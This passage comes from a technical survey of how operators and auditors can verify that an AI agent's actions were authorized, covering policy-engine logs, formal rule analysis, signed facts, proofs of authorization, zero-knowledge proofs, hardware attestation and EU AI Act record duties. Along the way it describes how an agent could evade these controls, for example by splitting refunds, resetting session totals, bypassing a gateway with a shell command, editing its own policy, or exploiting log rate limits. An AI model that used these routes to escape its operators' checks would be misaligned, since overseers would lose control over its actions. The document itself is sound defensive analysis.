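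The verifier also needs to know where each fact came from, and the list of fields has no separate entry for this. The input may contain the name "John" without showing whether it came from a signed token or from the agent. Replaying a decision under Dogwood's rules about sequences also requires the relevant earlier events in the session, and losing one can change the result.

If the replay agrees with the log, the recorded decision follows from the recorded inputs, but showing that the entry existed in May requires an outside timestamp or checkpoint. The engine may also not have been enforcing its decisions. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode that shows what a rule would decide before an operator enforces it, and AI SDK has a similar "shadow mode" that approves every call. A "deny" logged in either mode didn't block the action. A verifier therefore needs the decision that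 took effect, which AI SDK reports alongside the policy's decision.

Operators can also configure Open Policy Agent in ways that remove evidence:

- A masking rule can erase a field or replace its value, for instance to hide a password. The log lists the affected fields, and a verifier should treat each of them as missing.
- A drop rule can leave out whole classes of decisions. An operator that dropped every "allow" would be left with a log full of denials, which might look impressively strict.
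- OPA discards entries above an optional rate limit. An agent could exploit this by making a burst of harmless requests around a damaging one.
- If the results of outside lookups make an entry too large to upload, OPA removes them and keeps the rest.

In AI SDK's shadow wrapper, which can also enforce decisions, a logging failure never blocks the agent, so an action can go ahead without leaving a record. AI SDK suggests logging inside the approval step for operators who want the agent to wait for the log.

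### When the log lacks a field

Masking the amounts of refunds might look like a sensible way to protect privacy, but it would prevent anyone from checking a rule about amounts. Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. Let π be a rule, F(π) the fields it requires, and L the log. Then:

if a field f in F(π) is missing from every entry in L that could supply it, π(L) = undecidable

The proof is that a verdict requires every field in F(π). Since no relevant entry contains f, the recorded fields can't cover F(π), so the log can't produce a verdict. Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it means that the format of a log determines which rules anyone can check, and an operator chooses that format before the agent acts. If the log omits refund amounts, recording more refunds doesn't make this rule checkable.

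They propose measuring the share of rules that a record can decide:

decidability rate = rules with a verdict / all rules

If a shop has ten rules, four of which depend on the amount, omitting that one field reduces the rate to 0.6.

The result depends on which fields count as required. Only John may issue refunds, so a verifier can tell that Maria's refund broke the rule even if the log omits amounts. The three-valued method of Garg and colleagues handles this case because it evaluates "false and unknown" as false. Without amounts, though, the verifier can't tell whether John's refunds followed the rule. The verifier could therefore use the log to disprove the claim that every refund followed the rule, but not to confirm it if John issued any refunds.

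If a log contains no trace of a field, nobody can recover that field from the log later, although another party may have recorded the same fact. The payment company, for example, would know the amount of each refund. An operator can most reliably avoid this problem by listing every field its rules depend on and designing the log from that list.

### Rules that miss their authors' intent

A replay can't reveal that a rule is wrong, because it applies the same wrong rule again. Some errors are visible in the rule itself, and a program called Cedar Analysis can find them. It turns the rules into mathematical formulas and proves statements about all possible requests, where ordinary tests cover only the requests someone thought to try. AWS gives four examples:

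- One rule can never allow anything, because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum.
- Another always allows a discount, because it accepts orders of at least 100 items and also orders of fewer than 100.
- Two rules conflict. One permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and the other forbids them any refund below $500, so the first has no effect.
- A change makes a policy looser while appearing to make it stricter. The old rule refused bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and the new one refuses them only above 200 items. An order of 73 would now get the discount.

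None of these checks would catch the mistake in the refund rule. A limit of just under $500 is as consistent as a limit of exactly $500, and nothing in the code shows which one the policy's writers intended. The best remedy is for whoever is responsible for the policy to decide some example cases by hand, especially at the boundaries, which here means refunds of $499, $500 and $501. OPA's testing tool can run these examples whenever someone changes the rules. If the operator stores them with each policy version, a later verifier can also use them as evidence of what the writers meant.

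If a rule is important, a second person could write it independently from the same requirement. Cedar Analysis could then compare the two versions and show whether one is more permissive. This would be especially useful when a language model has translated the rule from English, since the model may produce valid code that doesn't match the requirement.

Using Cedar doesn't prove that anyone ran these analyses. AWS offers a setting that accepts any rule that passes basic format checks. A customer who relies on formal analysis should therefore ask to see the results for the policy version in force.

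### False facts and signed facts

The agent supplies the amount in a refund request, but it gains little by misstating it if the gateway passes the same figure to the payment service, because a request for $90 then produces a refund of $90. A false order date doesn't affect whether the payment goes through. AWS's 90-day rule takes the date from the tool call, which the model writes. An agent could enter last week's date for a purchase from two years ago, and the engine would allow the refund. A replay would confirm the decision, since the log would contain the same false date.

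Surapani and colleagues warn of decisions that rest on "attributes produced by the very model" they are supposed to control. Here the engine should get the date from the shop's order database. AWS's rule for bulk discounts is safer in this respect, because it takes the customer's status from a signed token that the model can't alter.

A verifier who distrusts the operator may not trust its database either. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that outside institutions sign the facts. The idea comes from human professions. A doctor can't prescribe a controlled drug on their own word alone, because others must confirm the patient's record, the doctor's licence and the absence of dangerous interactions. For an agent that wants to release new software, the procedure is as follows:

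1. The agent tells a central hub what it wants to do. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts it requires.
2. The agent asks a separate service for each fact. One reports on the tests, another on the code review, and a third on a security scan.
3. Each service signs its answer together with its own name, the identifier and an expiry time.
4. The hub checks the signatures against keys it already holds. It rejects the request if any answer is missing, has expired or belongs to a different identifier.
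5. A Cedar policy then decides. In the example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved the change, no comments may remain unresolved, and the scan must have found no serious vulnerabilities.
6. If the policy allows the release, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrowly limited token. It logs the decision with the signed answers.

The agent delivers the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. A third party can later check every signature and run the policy again.

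A signed fact may still be false, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the scheme depends on honest, independent services with secure keys. In the software example, one firm might well run all three services. A fact can also change before its signature expires. If a licence can be revoked at any moment, the signature confirming it needs a short expiry time, or the licence needs to be checked just before the action.

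In the published example, the test service signs the results and the identifier, but its message doesn't specify the version of the code. An agent could therefore submit harmless code for testing and then release different code, unless another record ties the identifier to one version and the service tested that version. Adding the code's hash to every signed message would prevent this.

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype but reports no performance measurements. Collecting several signatures takes time and effort, so the scheme makes most sense for rare actions with serious consequences.

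### Splitting an action to stay under a limit

An agent that wants to refund $1,200 can make three refunds of $400. Each one satisfies the rule, and Cedar can't connect them because it considers every request separately. Dogwood can add them up. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids a transfer once the total for the last five minutes, including the new transfer, reaches 3,000:

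a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≥ 3,000 → deny

With transfers of 1,000 each, the engine allows two and denies the third.

The total covers only one session, however, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. An agent that can set this identifier can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS warns that its similar limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller. AWS also restricts each condition to the last 24 hours, so an agent could spread its refunds over several days. Adding or changing a temporal rule ends open sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history.

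The total is better kept where the agent can't reset it, such as in the payment service. The service could add up all refunds for an order across sessions and refuse any refund that would take the total above the purchase price. A verifier could later recompute the total from the payment records.

Dogwood counts events, not different people, so one manager who approves twice can satisfy a rule that requires two approvals. To prevent this, the rule has to name two separate roles, or another system has to check that the approvers are different people.

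Splitting is much harder to control when the agent collects information instead of money. An assistant with permission to read a calendar, some emails and a list of contacts may combine them to work out something that none reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits this kind of accumulation according to the task. Salfeld-Nebgen's signed facts don't solve the problem either, because each step towards a harmful goal may be legitimate.

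### Paths around the check

A gateway helps only if the agent can't bypass it. Security engineers call the requirement to check every attempted access "complete mediation". Surapani and colleagues compare six places for the check:

| Where the check runs | Main gap |
|---|---|
| Next to the model | Software may call a tool by another route |
| In the program that coordinates the agent's steps | It works only for that framework |
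| In a wrapper around each tool | It misses hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway or tool server | It may not know the task, or whether planted text prompted the call |
| In the operating system or a sandbox | It can't tell whether an email or a payment fits the task |
| In the service that carries out the action | It often knows only whose credential the agent used |

Checks near the model have more information about the task but are easier to avoid than checks near the service, so Surapani and colleagues recommend using several together.

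An agent can also use a general-purpose tool to get around a specific rule. In AI SDK's example, the policy stops an agent from publishing code with its Git tool, but the agent can still publish it by running "git push" with its command-line tool. AI SDK recommends converting such commands into the form that the original rule checks, and denying any command that can't be interpreted with certainty. It also recommends running untrusted programs in a sandbox, because even an approved tool may do more than its input describes.

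The best protection is to give only the gateway a working credential, so that any direct call from the agent to the payment service fails. A verifier can test this by comparing the payment service's records with the engine's decisions. Every refund should match one "allow" decision. If a refund has no match, either it bypassed the check or its log entry was lost.

### Permissive defaults and editable policies

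Cedar denies a request that no rule covers, whereas AI SDK allows it unless the policy contains a default that denies it. Without that default, if an operator writes rules for ten tools and then adds an eleventh, every call to the new tool will run. AI SDK also has an optional mode that allows every call if the policy file is missing, but it denies the call if the policy engine fails.

The policy engine should deny any action that no rule covers, and the system should not start without a policy. For tools that an agent discovers while it works, AI SDK can send every call that no rule matches to a person. A verifier can test the default by running a made-up request that no rule covers through the policy engine. If the engine allows it, an "allow" in the log may mean only that nobody had considered the action.

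An agent that can edit the policy could add the permissions it lacks. Adding a rule to AWS's service takes a single command, which a coding agent with an administrator's account could run. Because "forbid" overrides "permit" in Cedar, an operator can protect its most important limits from added permissions by writing them as forbid rules. But an agent that can also delete rules could remove those limits. The people responsible for the policy should therefore use accounts that the agent can't access, and two of them should review each change.

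The data a policy relies on needs the same protection as its rules. OPA can take lists of roles and permissions from outside sources, and operators can update these lists without changing any rule. An agent that can add its user to the list of supervisors gets the same result as one that rewrites the rule about supervisors.

An agent might loosen a rule, act and then restore it, as an administrator might briefly suspend a review requirement. The verifier should therefore compare the policy version in each logged decision with the versions that people approved. An unapproved version that appears for only two minutes deserves investigation.

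### Rules that need judgment

Every rule so far compares recorded values, such as names, amounts and dates. Nian and colleagues call these structural policies and restrict their results to them. A semantic rule depends on meaning. For example, whether an email "discloses nothing confidential" depends on what the text reveals, what the recipient already knows and what the firm regards as confidential. Nian and colleagues leave open which semantic rules a program could decide from a log. AI SDK's advice is to use a policy engine only where someone can point to a field and write an exact check on it.

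Operators often replace a semantic rule with a structural one that comes close:

| Rule that needs judgment | Structural substitute | What the substitute gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose nothing confidential | No outside email after the agent opens a file labelled confidential | Misses secrets in unlabelled files and blocks harmless emails |
| Refund customers who have a good reason | Refund less than $500, within 90 days of the order | Accepts invented reasons and refuses deserving late claims |
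| Send clients only what they need | Send only files whose hashes a person approved | Allows a file that the person approved by mistake |

Such substitutes are useful, but an operator that follows a rule in the second column hasn't proved that it follows the corresponding rule in the first. Its claims to customers should therefore use the wording of the rule that the engine checked.

Another approach is to let a content filter make the judgment and give its result to the engine. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only if a filter finds no account numbers in the accompanying text. The engine can check exactly whether the filter's count is zero, but the count may be wrong, and replaying the decision with the stored count would repeat the error. To test the judgment, a verifier needs the original text and the version of the filter that was used.

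When a rule depends on meaning, people have to read at least some of the material. If the document agent sent 500 emails, a program could compare every recipient and attachment with the approved list, and an auditor could read 30 randomly chosen attachments for confidential content. If the auditor found nothing, as many as 9% of the attachments could still plausibly contain something confidential. The firm could claim that all 500 emails went to approved recipients, but not that all were free of confidential information.

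## Proofs of authorization and of execution

When a policy engine returns "allow", its log records the decision but not the reasoning behind it, so a verifier who doubts the decision has to run the engine again. A log entry could instead contain a formal proof that the policy permitted the action. The proof derives this conclusion from accepted statements in a series of steps. A short program can check that each step follows the rules, so the verifier doesn't have to trust whoever found the proof.

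### Proofs on demand

*An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that lets anyone act without a prior check, but an auditor may later demand a proof that they had permission. The system is meant for private data that passes between many parties, where no single component could check every use. The paper uses "agent" for any party, human or software.

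A log entry in this system has three parts:

entry = ⟨action, conditions, obligations⟩

In one example, a policy lets people aged 21 or over drink alcohol if they pay $10 for each drink. Alice's log entry for a beer records the drink, the certified facts that she is old enough and that beer is alcoholic, and a reference to the payment. To pass the audit, she derives "Alice may drink beer" from the policy and these logged facts. She must pay again for a second beer, because the policy marks the payment as an obligation that applies separately to each drink.

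A proof can rely on a condition only if the party logged it at the time. If a policy permits an action only between 4 p.m. and 4:30 p.m. on one day, someone who acts in that half hour without logging the time can't justify the action later. Losing a record therefore hurts the party under audit, whereas under Zhao and colleagues' decision rule it can turn a violation into an undecidable case. The difference comes from who bears the burden of proof. The auditor still never learns of an action that the party didn't log and nobody else observed.

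Responsibility can move from one party to another during an audit. If Bob printed a document because Alice told him he could, Bob passes the audit by showing her message. The auditor then asks Alice to prove that she had the right to give him permission. Cederquist and colleagues show that this process always ends. They also show that a party can be sure of passing any audit if it looks for a proof before each action and logs the conditions and obligations that the proof uses. Their software checks the proofs, but they left secure logging and revoking permissions to future work.

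In the press email case, this system would have let the email go out. The firm would then have failed the audit, because it had no grant to build a proof from.

### A kernel that requires the proof first

Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, moved the proof to before the action. A small trusted program, the kernel, provides the only route to a protected resource such as a file system. The application that wants to use the resource is untrusted and has to find the proof itself. For an operation with input v and proof p, the procedure is:

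1. A checker confirms that p proves that the kernel permits this operation on v. It can do this in advance by analysing the application's code, or when the application makes the call.
2. The kernel adds p to its log.
3. It performs the operation and gets a result, s.
4. It signs a statement that it performed the operation on v with result s.
5. It adds this statement to the log and returns it to the application with the result.

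The log therefore contains separate evidence of permission and of execution. If the machine crashes during step 3, the log will contain a proof of permission but no confirmation, and an auditor can't tell from the log whether the operation took place.

The proofs consist of statements in the form "A says P", which means that principal A has committed to P, for example by signing it. This doesn't make P true. From "A says P" and "A says (if P, then Q)", anyone may derive "A says Q", but not "B says Q", because one principal's statements don't bind another.

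Suppose the document agent, D, wants to read a file called contract.pdf that belongs to Alvarez. K is the kernel, and the rule in line 1 is the main one from the paper's file system example:

1. K says: for any X, Y, mode m and file f, if X says Request(m, f), K says Owns(Y, f) and Y says Allow(X, m, f), then Permitted(m, f).
2. D says Request(read, contract.pdf).
3. K says Owns(Alvarez, contract.pdf).
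4. Alvarez says Allow(D, read, contract.pdf).
5. Put D for X, Alvarez for Y, "read" for m and contract.pdf for f in line 1. Lines 2, 3 and 4 then satisfy its three conditions.
6. Therefore K says Permitted(read, contract.pdf).

The kernel logs this proof, opens the file and signs a statement that it did so. If D had asked to overwrite the file, line 4 would not have matched, and D could not have completed the proof.

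### What the auditor recomputes

An auditor who receives this log entry verifies the signatures behind lines 2 and 4 and confirms that lines 1 and 3 belong to the kernel's published rules. The auditor then repeats the substitution in line 5 and compares the conclusion with the operation the kernel signed for. The auditor doesn't need to trust the document agent, which built the proof, but does have to trust the kernel to log every operation and describe it correctly. The signature in line 4 proves only that somebody used Alvarez's key.

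Proofs can contain unnecessary material. In one of the paper's examples, a principal B signs a request for a remote operation on the text "ab". The logged proof also includes a signature by another principal, C, on a request for "cd". A fixed set of simplification rules removes C's signature and leaves B's, so B is accountable for the operation. Vaughan and colleagues prove that simplification always finishes and always gives the same result, so two auditors can't end up with different lists of responsible signers. An auditor may still want to know why C's signature was there, since it could indicate a faulty application.

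The logged proofs can also expose mistakes in the rules. Suppose an administrator adds a rule that anyone who may read a file and append to it may also open it for unrestricted reading and writing. That is a mistake, because someone who was only allowed to add text at the end of the file can now change what is already there. Anyone who exploits the rule has to cite it in a proof, so the log shows how they got access. An ordinary log entry that only records "allowed" would not reveal which rule was at fault.

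A second rule in the paper lets anyone who may overwrite a file also append to it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the users expect, and an administrator can judge that from real cases in the logged proofs. But a bad rule that nobody has used won't appear in the log. Successful proofs also won't show that a rule is too strict, which is a reason to log rejected attempts as well.

Vaughan and colleagues were still building the programming language for this system and reported no measurements. They expected practical difficulties with long proofs and with expired or revoked signatures. They also assumed that each request came from the principal named in it.

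### Proving authorization without showing the request

A proof in the kernel's log reveals file names, owners and permissions to everyone who checks it. The firm may not want a customer to learn about its other clients this way. A zero-knowledge proof can show the customer that a request satisfied a policy without revealing the private details.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define what such a proof should establish for an agent's request. The verifier receives a public statement x, and the prover keeps private data w, known as the witness:

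x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c)

In the public statement, id is the agent's identifier, h_q is a hash of the request, h_c is a hash of the circumstances, and pid identifies the policy and its version. The last two items are a number for one-time use, n, and a time, t. The witness contains the agent's secret key sk, a random value ρ, private attributes such as an employee's clearance level, the request q itself, and the circumstances c. The proof shows that the prover knows a witness for which four conditions hold together:

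R(x, w) = 1 ⇔ Commit(sk, ρ) = id ∧ H(q) = h_q ∧ H(c) = h_c ∧ P(attrs, q, c) = 1

Leaving out any one of the four would allow a different kind of misuse:

| Part | Condition | What could go wrong without it | State of the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Commit(sk, ρ) = id | Another agent could use the proof as its own | Implemented |
| Request | H(q) = h_q | The agent could use a proof for one email to send another | Implemented for a whole plan, not for each resource and action |
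| Context | H(c) = h_c | The agent could use the proof in circumstances that it doesn't cover | Not implemented |
| Policy | P(attrs, q, c) = 1 | The proof would have no connection to permission | One fixed policy, with no version in the public statement |

Someone could still present a valid proof twice, so the gateway keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted and rejects any proof with a repeated number or a time outside its window. The proof covers n and t, so nobody can present it again under a new number or time. But only the gateway's list can expose a repeated number, so a verifier who has only the proof can't tell how many times the gateway accepted it.

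The prototype uses Groth16, a common proof system with small proofs. A developer writes the conditions as a circuit, a fixed set of equations called constraints. A setup procedure then produces one key for creating proofs and another for verifying them. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from that setup can forge proofs, so a customer should not accept a setup that the firm ran alone. The policy is part of the circuit, so changing a rule requires a new circuit and a new setup.

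According to the paper, the prototype's circuit confirms that a private plan matches its public SHA-256 hash. But the circuit has only 531 constraints, and computing SHA-256 inside a circuit of this kind normally takes tens of thousands. The software presumably computes the hash outside the circuit. If so, the proof fixes the public hash but doesn't show that it belongs to the plan that passed the policy check, so an agent could pair an approved plan with a different plan's hash. No independent party has audited the circuit.

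The model also covers only one agent and one gateway. If the document agent hands work to a second agent, a proof that the second agent satisfied its local policy doesn't show that the first agent passed on the necessary authority. Each handover would also have to follow the narrowing rule that chains of delegation tokens use. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave handovers between agents and full security proofs for later work.

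### What these proofs cost

Two sets of measurements from 2026 show the resources needed to prove a small authorization check. Zhou built an optional Groth16 circuit for CATP, the system that logs permission decisions for coding agents. The circuit checks a narrower condition than CATP's full policy language can express.

| | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 531 | 13,284 |
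| Time to create a proof | 352 ms | 51 ms |
| Time to verify it | 309 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes | 256 bytes |
| Includes starting the program | Yes | No |

Zhou's circuit has 25 times as many constraints, yet creating a proof took about a seventh of the time. The two tests used different computers and software, but the comparison suggests that most of the time measured in the first test was spent starting the program. When Zhou included compiling the circuit and other preparation, the median rose to 503 ms.

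The first prototype also takes 62 ms to prepare its private data, for a total of about 0.72 seconds per request. If every tool call needs its own proof, an agent that makes 200 calls a minute would need 145 seconds of proof work per minute with this prototype, and about 10 seconds with Zhou's times for a program that is already running.

Proving the computation of the AI model itself is a far larger task. Creating a Groth16 proof takes longer as the number of constraints grows, and Zhou's prover handled roughly 260,000 constraints a second. A language model with a billion parameters performs about a billion multiplications for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. With one constraint per multiplication, that prover would need about an hour per token:

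10⁹ / 260,000 ≈ 3,800 seconds

This only illustrates the scale. Specialised proof systems need much less computation per operation because they treat a whole matrix multiplication as one object. However, an operator seldom needs such a proof to settle questions of authority. It would show that a particular model produced a particular tool call from a particular input, but a model that runs correctly can still produce a forbidden call.

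### Certificates that come with the action

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that a receiving system should refuse an agent's action unless a proof of compliance comes with it. The certificate has six parts:

certificate = (policy, action, public data, verification key, hash of the parameters, proof)

The policy field also identifies the version of the compiler, the program that turned the policy into equations. Under this proposal, the mail gateway would check each email's certificate and reject the email if the check failed. It would not need to inspect the agent or repeat its work.

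To make a policy suitable for such proofs, Gabbay translates logic into arithmetic. Zero stands for true and any positive number for false. The translation has three main rules:

- "a = b" becomes (a − b)², which is zero only if the two are equal.
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q. Neither part can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both are zero.
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q, which is zero if at least one of them is.

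Suppose the firm numbers its outside contacts and its files. The agent may send file 42 to contact 7 or contact 9. For contact r and file a, the policy becomes:

(r − 7)² × (r − 9)² + (a − 42)²

Sending file 42 to contact 9 gives 4 × 0 + 0 = 0, so the policy permits it. If the newspaper is contact 12, sending it the same file gives 25 × 9 + 0 = 225, and the policy forbids it. For a permitted action, a cryptographic proof can show that the result is zero without revealing the contact or the file.

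The translation can also handle calculations with several steps. One of Gabbay's examples checks powers of numbers using a table in which each column contains a result and a pointer to the earlier result it follows from. A table that contains only the correct statement 2² = 4 fails, because the column for 2¹ = 2 is missing. An agent's proposed action could likewise be permitted but still be rejected for lack of evidence, which is what a verifier who can't see inside the agent would want.

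Gabbay proves that the arithmetic matches the logic but has not measured how long real certificates would take to produce. Alternatively, an operator could avoid rewriting an existing policy engine's rules as equations by running the engine inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and proves that it did so correctly.

### Hardware attestation

Using an attestation from the processor is a less computationally intensive way to show that a program ran. Many server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep out the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes this attestation as a signed statement that the environment "actually ran the code that the customer wanted to run".

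Suppose the firm runs its mail gateway in such an environment. The evidence comes about as follows:

1. As the gateway's program loads, the processor computes a hash of it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The gateway creates a signing key inside the protected area. It asks for an attestation that includes the matching public key and a random number from the verifier.
3. The processor's attestation system signs the measurement, the public key and the random number with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The signed statement is called a quote.
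4. The verifier checks the signature and its link to the manufacturer, and confirms that the random number is the right one and that the processor's security updates are current.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the one that the published gateway program should produce.

If everything matches, receipts signed with the new key should come from that program. The last step requires the firm to publish the program in a form that outsiders can rebuild exactly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists an open-source tool for computing the expected measurement.

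The measurement covers what the processor loaded at the start. If the gateway later reads its policy from a separate file, an operator could pair the published program with a policy that permits everything without changing the quote. The gateway should therefore include a hash of the policy in every receipt. Attestation uses a random number from the verifier to show that a quote is recent, so a verifier who checks a quote months later has to rely on an outside timestamp.

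### Attacks that extracted the keys

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to the machine can steal the keys behind this evidence (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They placed a small device between a server's memory and its main board. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

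The device can observe only encrypted data, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. The researchers controlled the operating system, so they could place the data they wanted in the memory they were watching and pause the protected program at chosen moments. While the program prepared a table of numbers for making a signature, they recorded the encrypted form of each entry. When the program later looked up an entry, they recognised the encrypted value and learned part of the secret. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

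Chuang and colleagues obtained a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign attestations for programs that had never run in a protected area. They also ran work on unprotected graphics processors and passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted an application's signing keys but not the attestation keys. That would be enough to defeat the mail gateway, because an operator who copied its receipt key could sign false receipts without forging a quote.

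Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came shortly before TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that they had extracted attestation keys for SGX, an older Intel technology. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the WireTap method to the current type.

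The manufacturers do not consider this a fault they need to fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real fix would require changing the processor's encryption hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out a software update for existing chips.

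The manufacturers assume that the user can trust the machine's owner. A court or customer can't assume this about a firm it suspects, because the firm has a motive to falsify receipts and, if it owns the server, the opportunity to attach such a device. Running the gateway in a large cloud provider's data centre helps, since the firm's staff can't open the machine, but the verifier then has to trust the provider. Some services have started to verify where a machine is, or to accept only processors listed as being in secure places.

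Physical security doesn't protect against every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using only software to extract the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A verifier should therefore check which processor model signed a quote and whether anyone had published an attack on that model by the time it signed. An outside timestamp from before the attack became known makes a forgery less likely but can't rule out one by someone who had already found the method.

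### Facts and policies that a proof takes for granted

A mathematically valid proof can rest on false information. The relation defined by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández requires the private attributes to satisfy the policy, but no separate condition requires anyone to have certified them. Suppose a policy requires a clearance level of at least 3. An agent without that clearance that runs its own proof software could enter 3, and the verifier would never see the number. To prevent this, the policy has to check an issuer's signature on the attribute, as with the signed facts that Salfeld-Nebgen proposes.

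The circumstances have the same weakness, because the hash h_c commits the agent to one description of them, which may be false. The gateway can avoid relying on the agent by computing this hash from its own records. In the kernel's file system, the kernel, not the agent, supplies the fact that Alvarez owns the contract, so the agent can't invent it.

A proof also can't show that the formal policy says what its authors meant. In symbols:

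R(x, w) = 1 ⇏ P_intended(attrs, q, c) = 1

AWS's refund rule was meant to allow refunds of $500 but excludes $500 itself, and proofs of compliance with it would still be valid. Translating a policy into equations adds another chance of error. If a circuit omits one condition, it accepts requests that the written policy forbids, even though the certificate names the right policy. Gabbay therefore lists the compiler and the choice of parameters among the things a certificate leaves unproved.

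The privacy of zero-knowledge proofs makes such mistakes harder to find. An auditor who reads the kernel's proofs can notice that someone got access through a badly written rule, but a zero-knowledge proof shows only that the request passed. Operators that use zero-knowledge proofs should retain the private data used to generate them, so that a court or an auditor under a duty of confidentiality can examine it.

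### When the executed action differs from the authorized one

Even with true facts and a correct policy, something can change between the check and the action. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the document agent wants to email a contract to the lawyer:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The policy check opens the file "outbox/contract.pdf", finds the approved contract and allows the email. The agent receives a valid proof. |
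| 10:00:02 | A second agent saves notes about another client under the same file name. |
| 10:00:03 | The mail program opens "outbox/contract.pdf" and sends the notes. |

The check was correct when it ran, and the proof will still verify years later. But the lawyer received a file that nobody approved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández express this gap as:

Verify(x, proof) = 1 ⇏ q_executed = q_authorized

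Authorizing the file's contents instead of its name would solve the problem in this example. The proof would contain the contract's hash, and the mail gateway would compare it with the hash of the file it is about to send. Munoz's draft for authorization records includes such a comparison. The kernel of Vaughan and colleagues provides part of this protection, because the proof and the operation must refer to the same input. In their file system, however, that input is a file name, so someone could have replaced the contents of contract.pdf after Alvarez allowed the agent to read it.

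Comparing hashes works only if the hash covers the whole request. Zhou's adapter gave two different commands the same hash, so a proof about that hash would have applied to both.

Now suppose that nobody changes the file, but the client dismisses the lawyer at 10:00:02. The gateway sends exactly the file that the check approved, to exactly the right address, and the hash matches. The email is still improper because the circumstances have changed. With c₁ for the circumstances at the check and c₂ for those at execution:

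Authorized(q, c₁) ⇏ Authorized(q, c₂)

A short validity period reduces this risk but can't remove it, since the dismissal in the example took effect within three seconds. The gateway can repeat the check immediately before sending. For facts held in one database, it can also lock the relevant record until the email is sent, but it can't lock a decision that the client announces by telephone. The policy should therefore specify which record counts and at what moment, for example the firm's list of approved recipients at the time of delivery.

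Proving a whole plan once instead of proving each call can save time, but it lengthens the gap between proof and action. If a task takes an hour, the last action may rest on facts that are an hour old, and the agent has more opportunities to depart from the plan.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat the link between the authorized and the executed request as an open problem. They suggest adding evidence from the moment of execution, such as hardware attestation or execution receipts. An attested gateway could use a single program to verify the proof, compare the hashes, recheck the circumstances and send the email. The attestation quote would then be evidence that this program handled the email. Zhou also mentions Keel, a commercial system whose documentation describes signed evidence tied to individual requests. Keel's guarantees depend on the route a request takes, and Zhou did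 not test them.

An attested gateway's record proves only what the gateway sent to the next system. If the lawyer's mail server rejects the email, the record correctly shows that the gateway sent it, even though the lawyer never received it. Payments and deletions take effect in another company's system, so the verifier also needs that company's record.

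## What regulators, auditors and courts ask of records

Keeping every log the law requires may not be enough to prove that an agent had permission to act. Even with excellent proof of permission, the operator may still have to pay for the damage.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III lists other uses, including screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. An agent that rejects job applications would probably be high-risk, while one that only emails a firm's documents probably wouldn't be. Under the Act, a provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. An operator is usually a deployer and may also be a provider.

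The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. Article 12 doesn't mention permission for individual actions. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A harness that writes its own log could therefore satisfy Article 12.

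The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Logs must identify the people who verified the results. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But a recital of the Act quoted by Mishcon de Reya allows one of them to be the person operating the system. It also suggests that the system's own log can be a sufficient record of both confirmations, in which case anyone who could write to the log could fake the second one.

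For other high-risk systems, Article 14 mainly concerns design. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says many companies would offer an organizational chart as evidence. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, and what triggers an intervention. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events can't satisfy even Article 12, because many serious failures arise in how people delegate work and exercise oversight. That interpretation would help verifiers, but the wording of Article 12 doesn't clearly support it.

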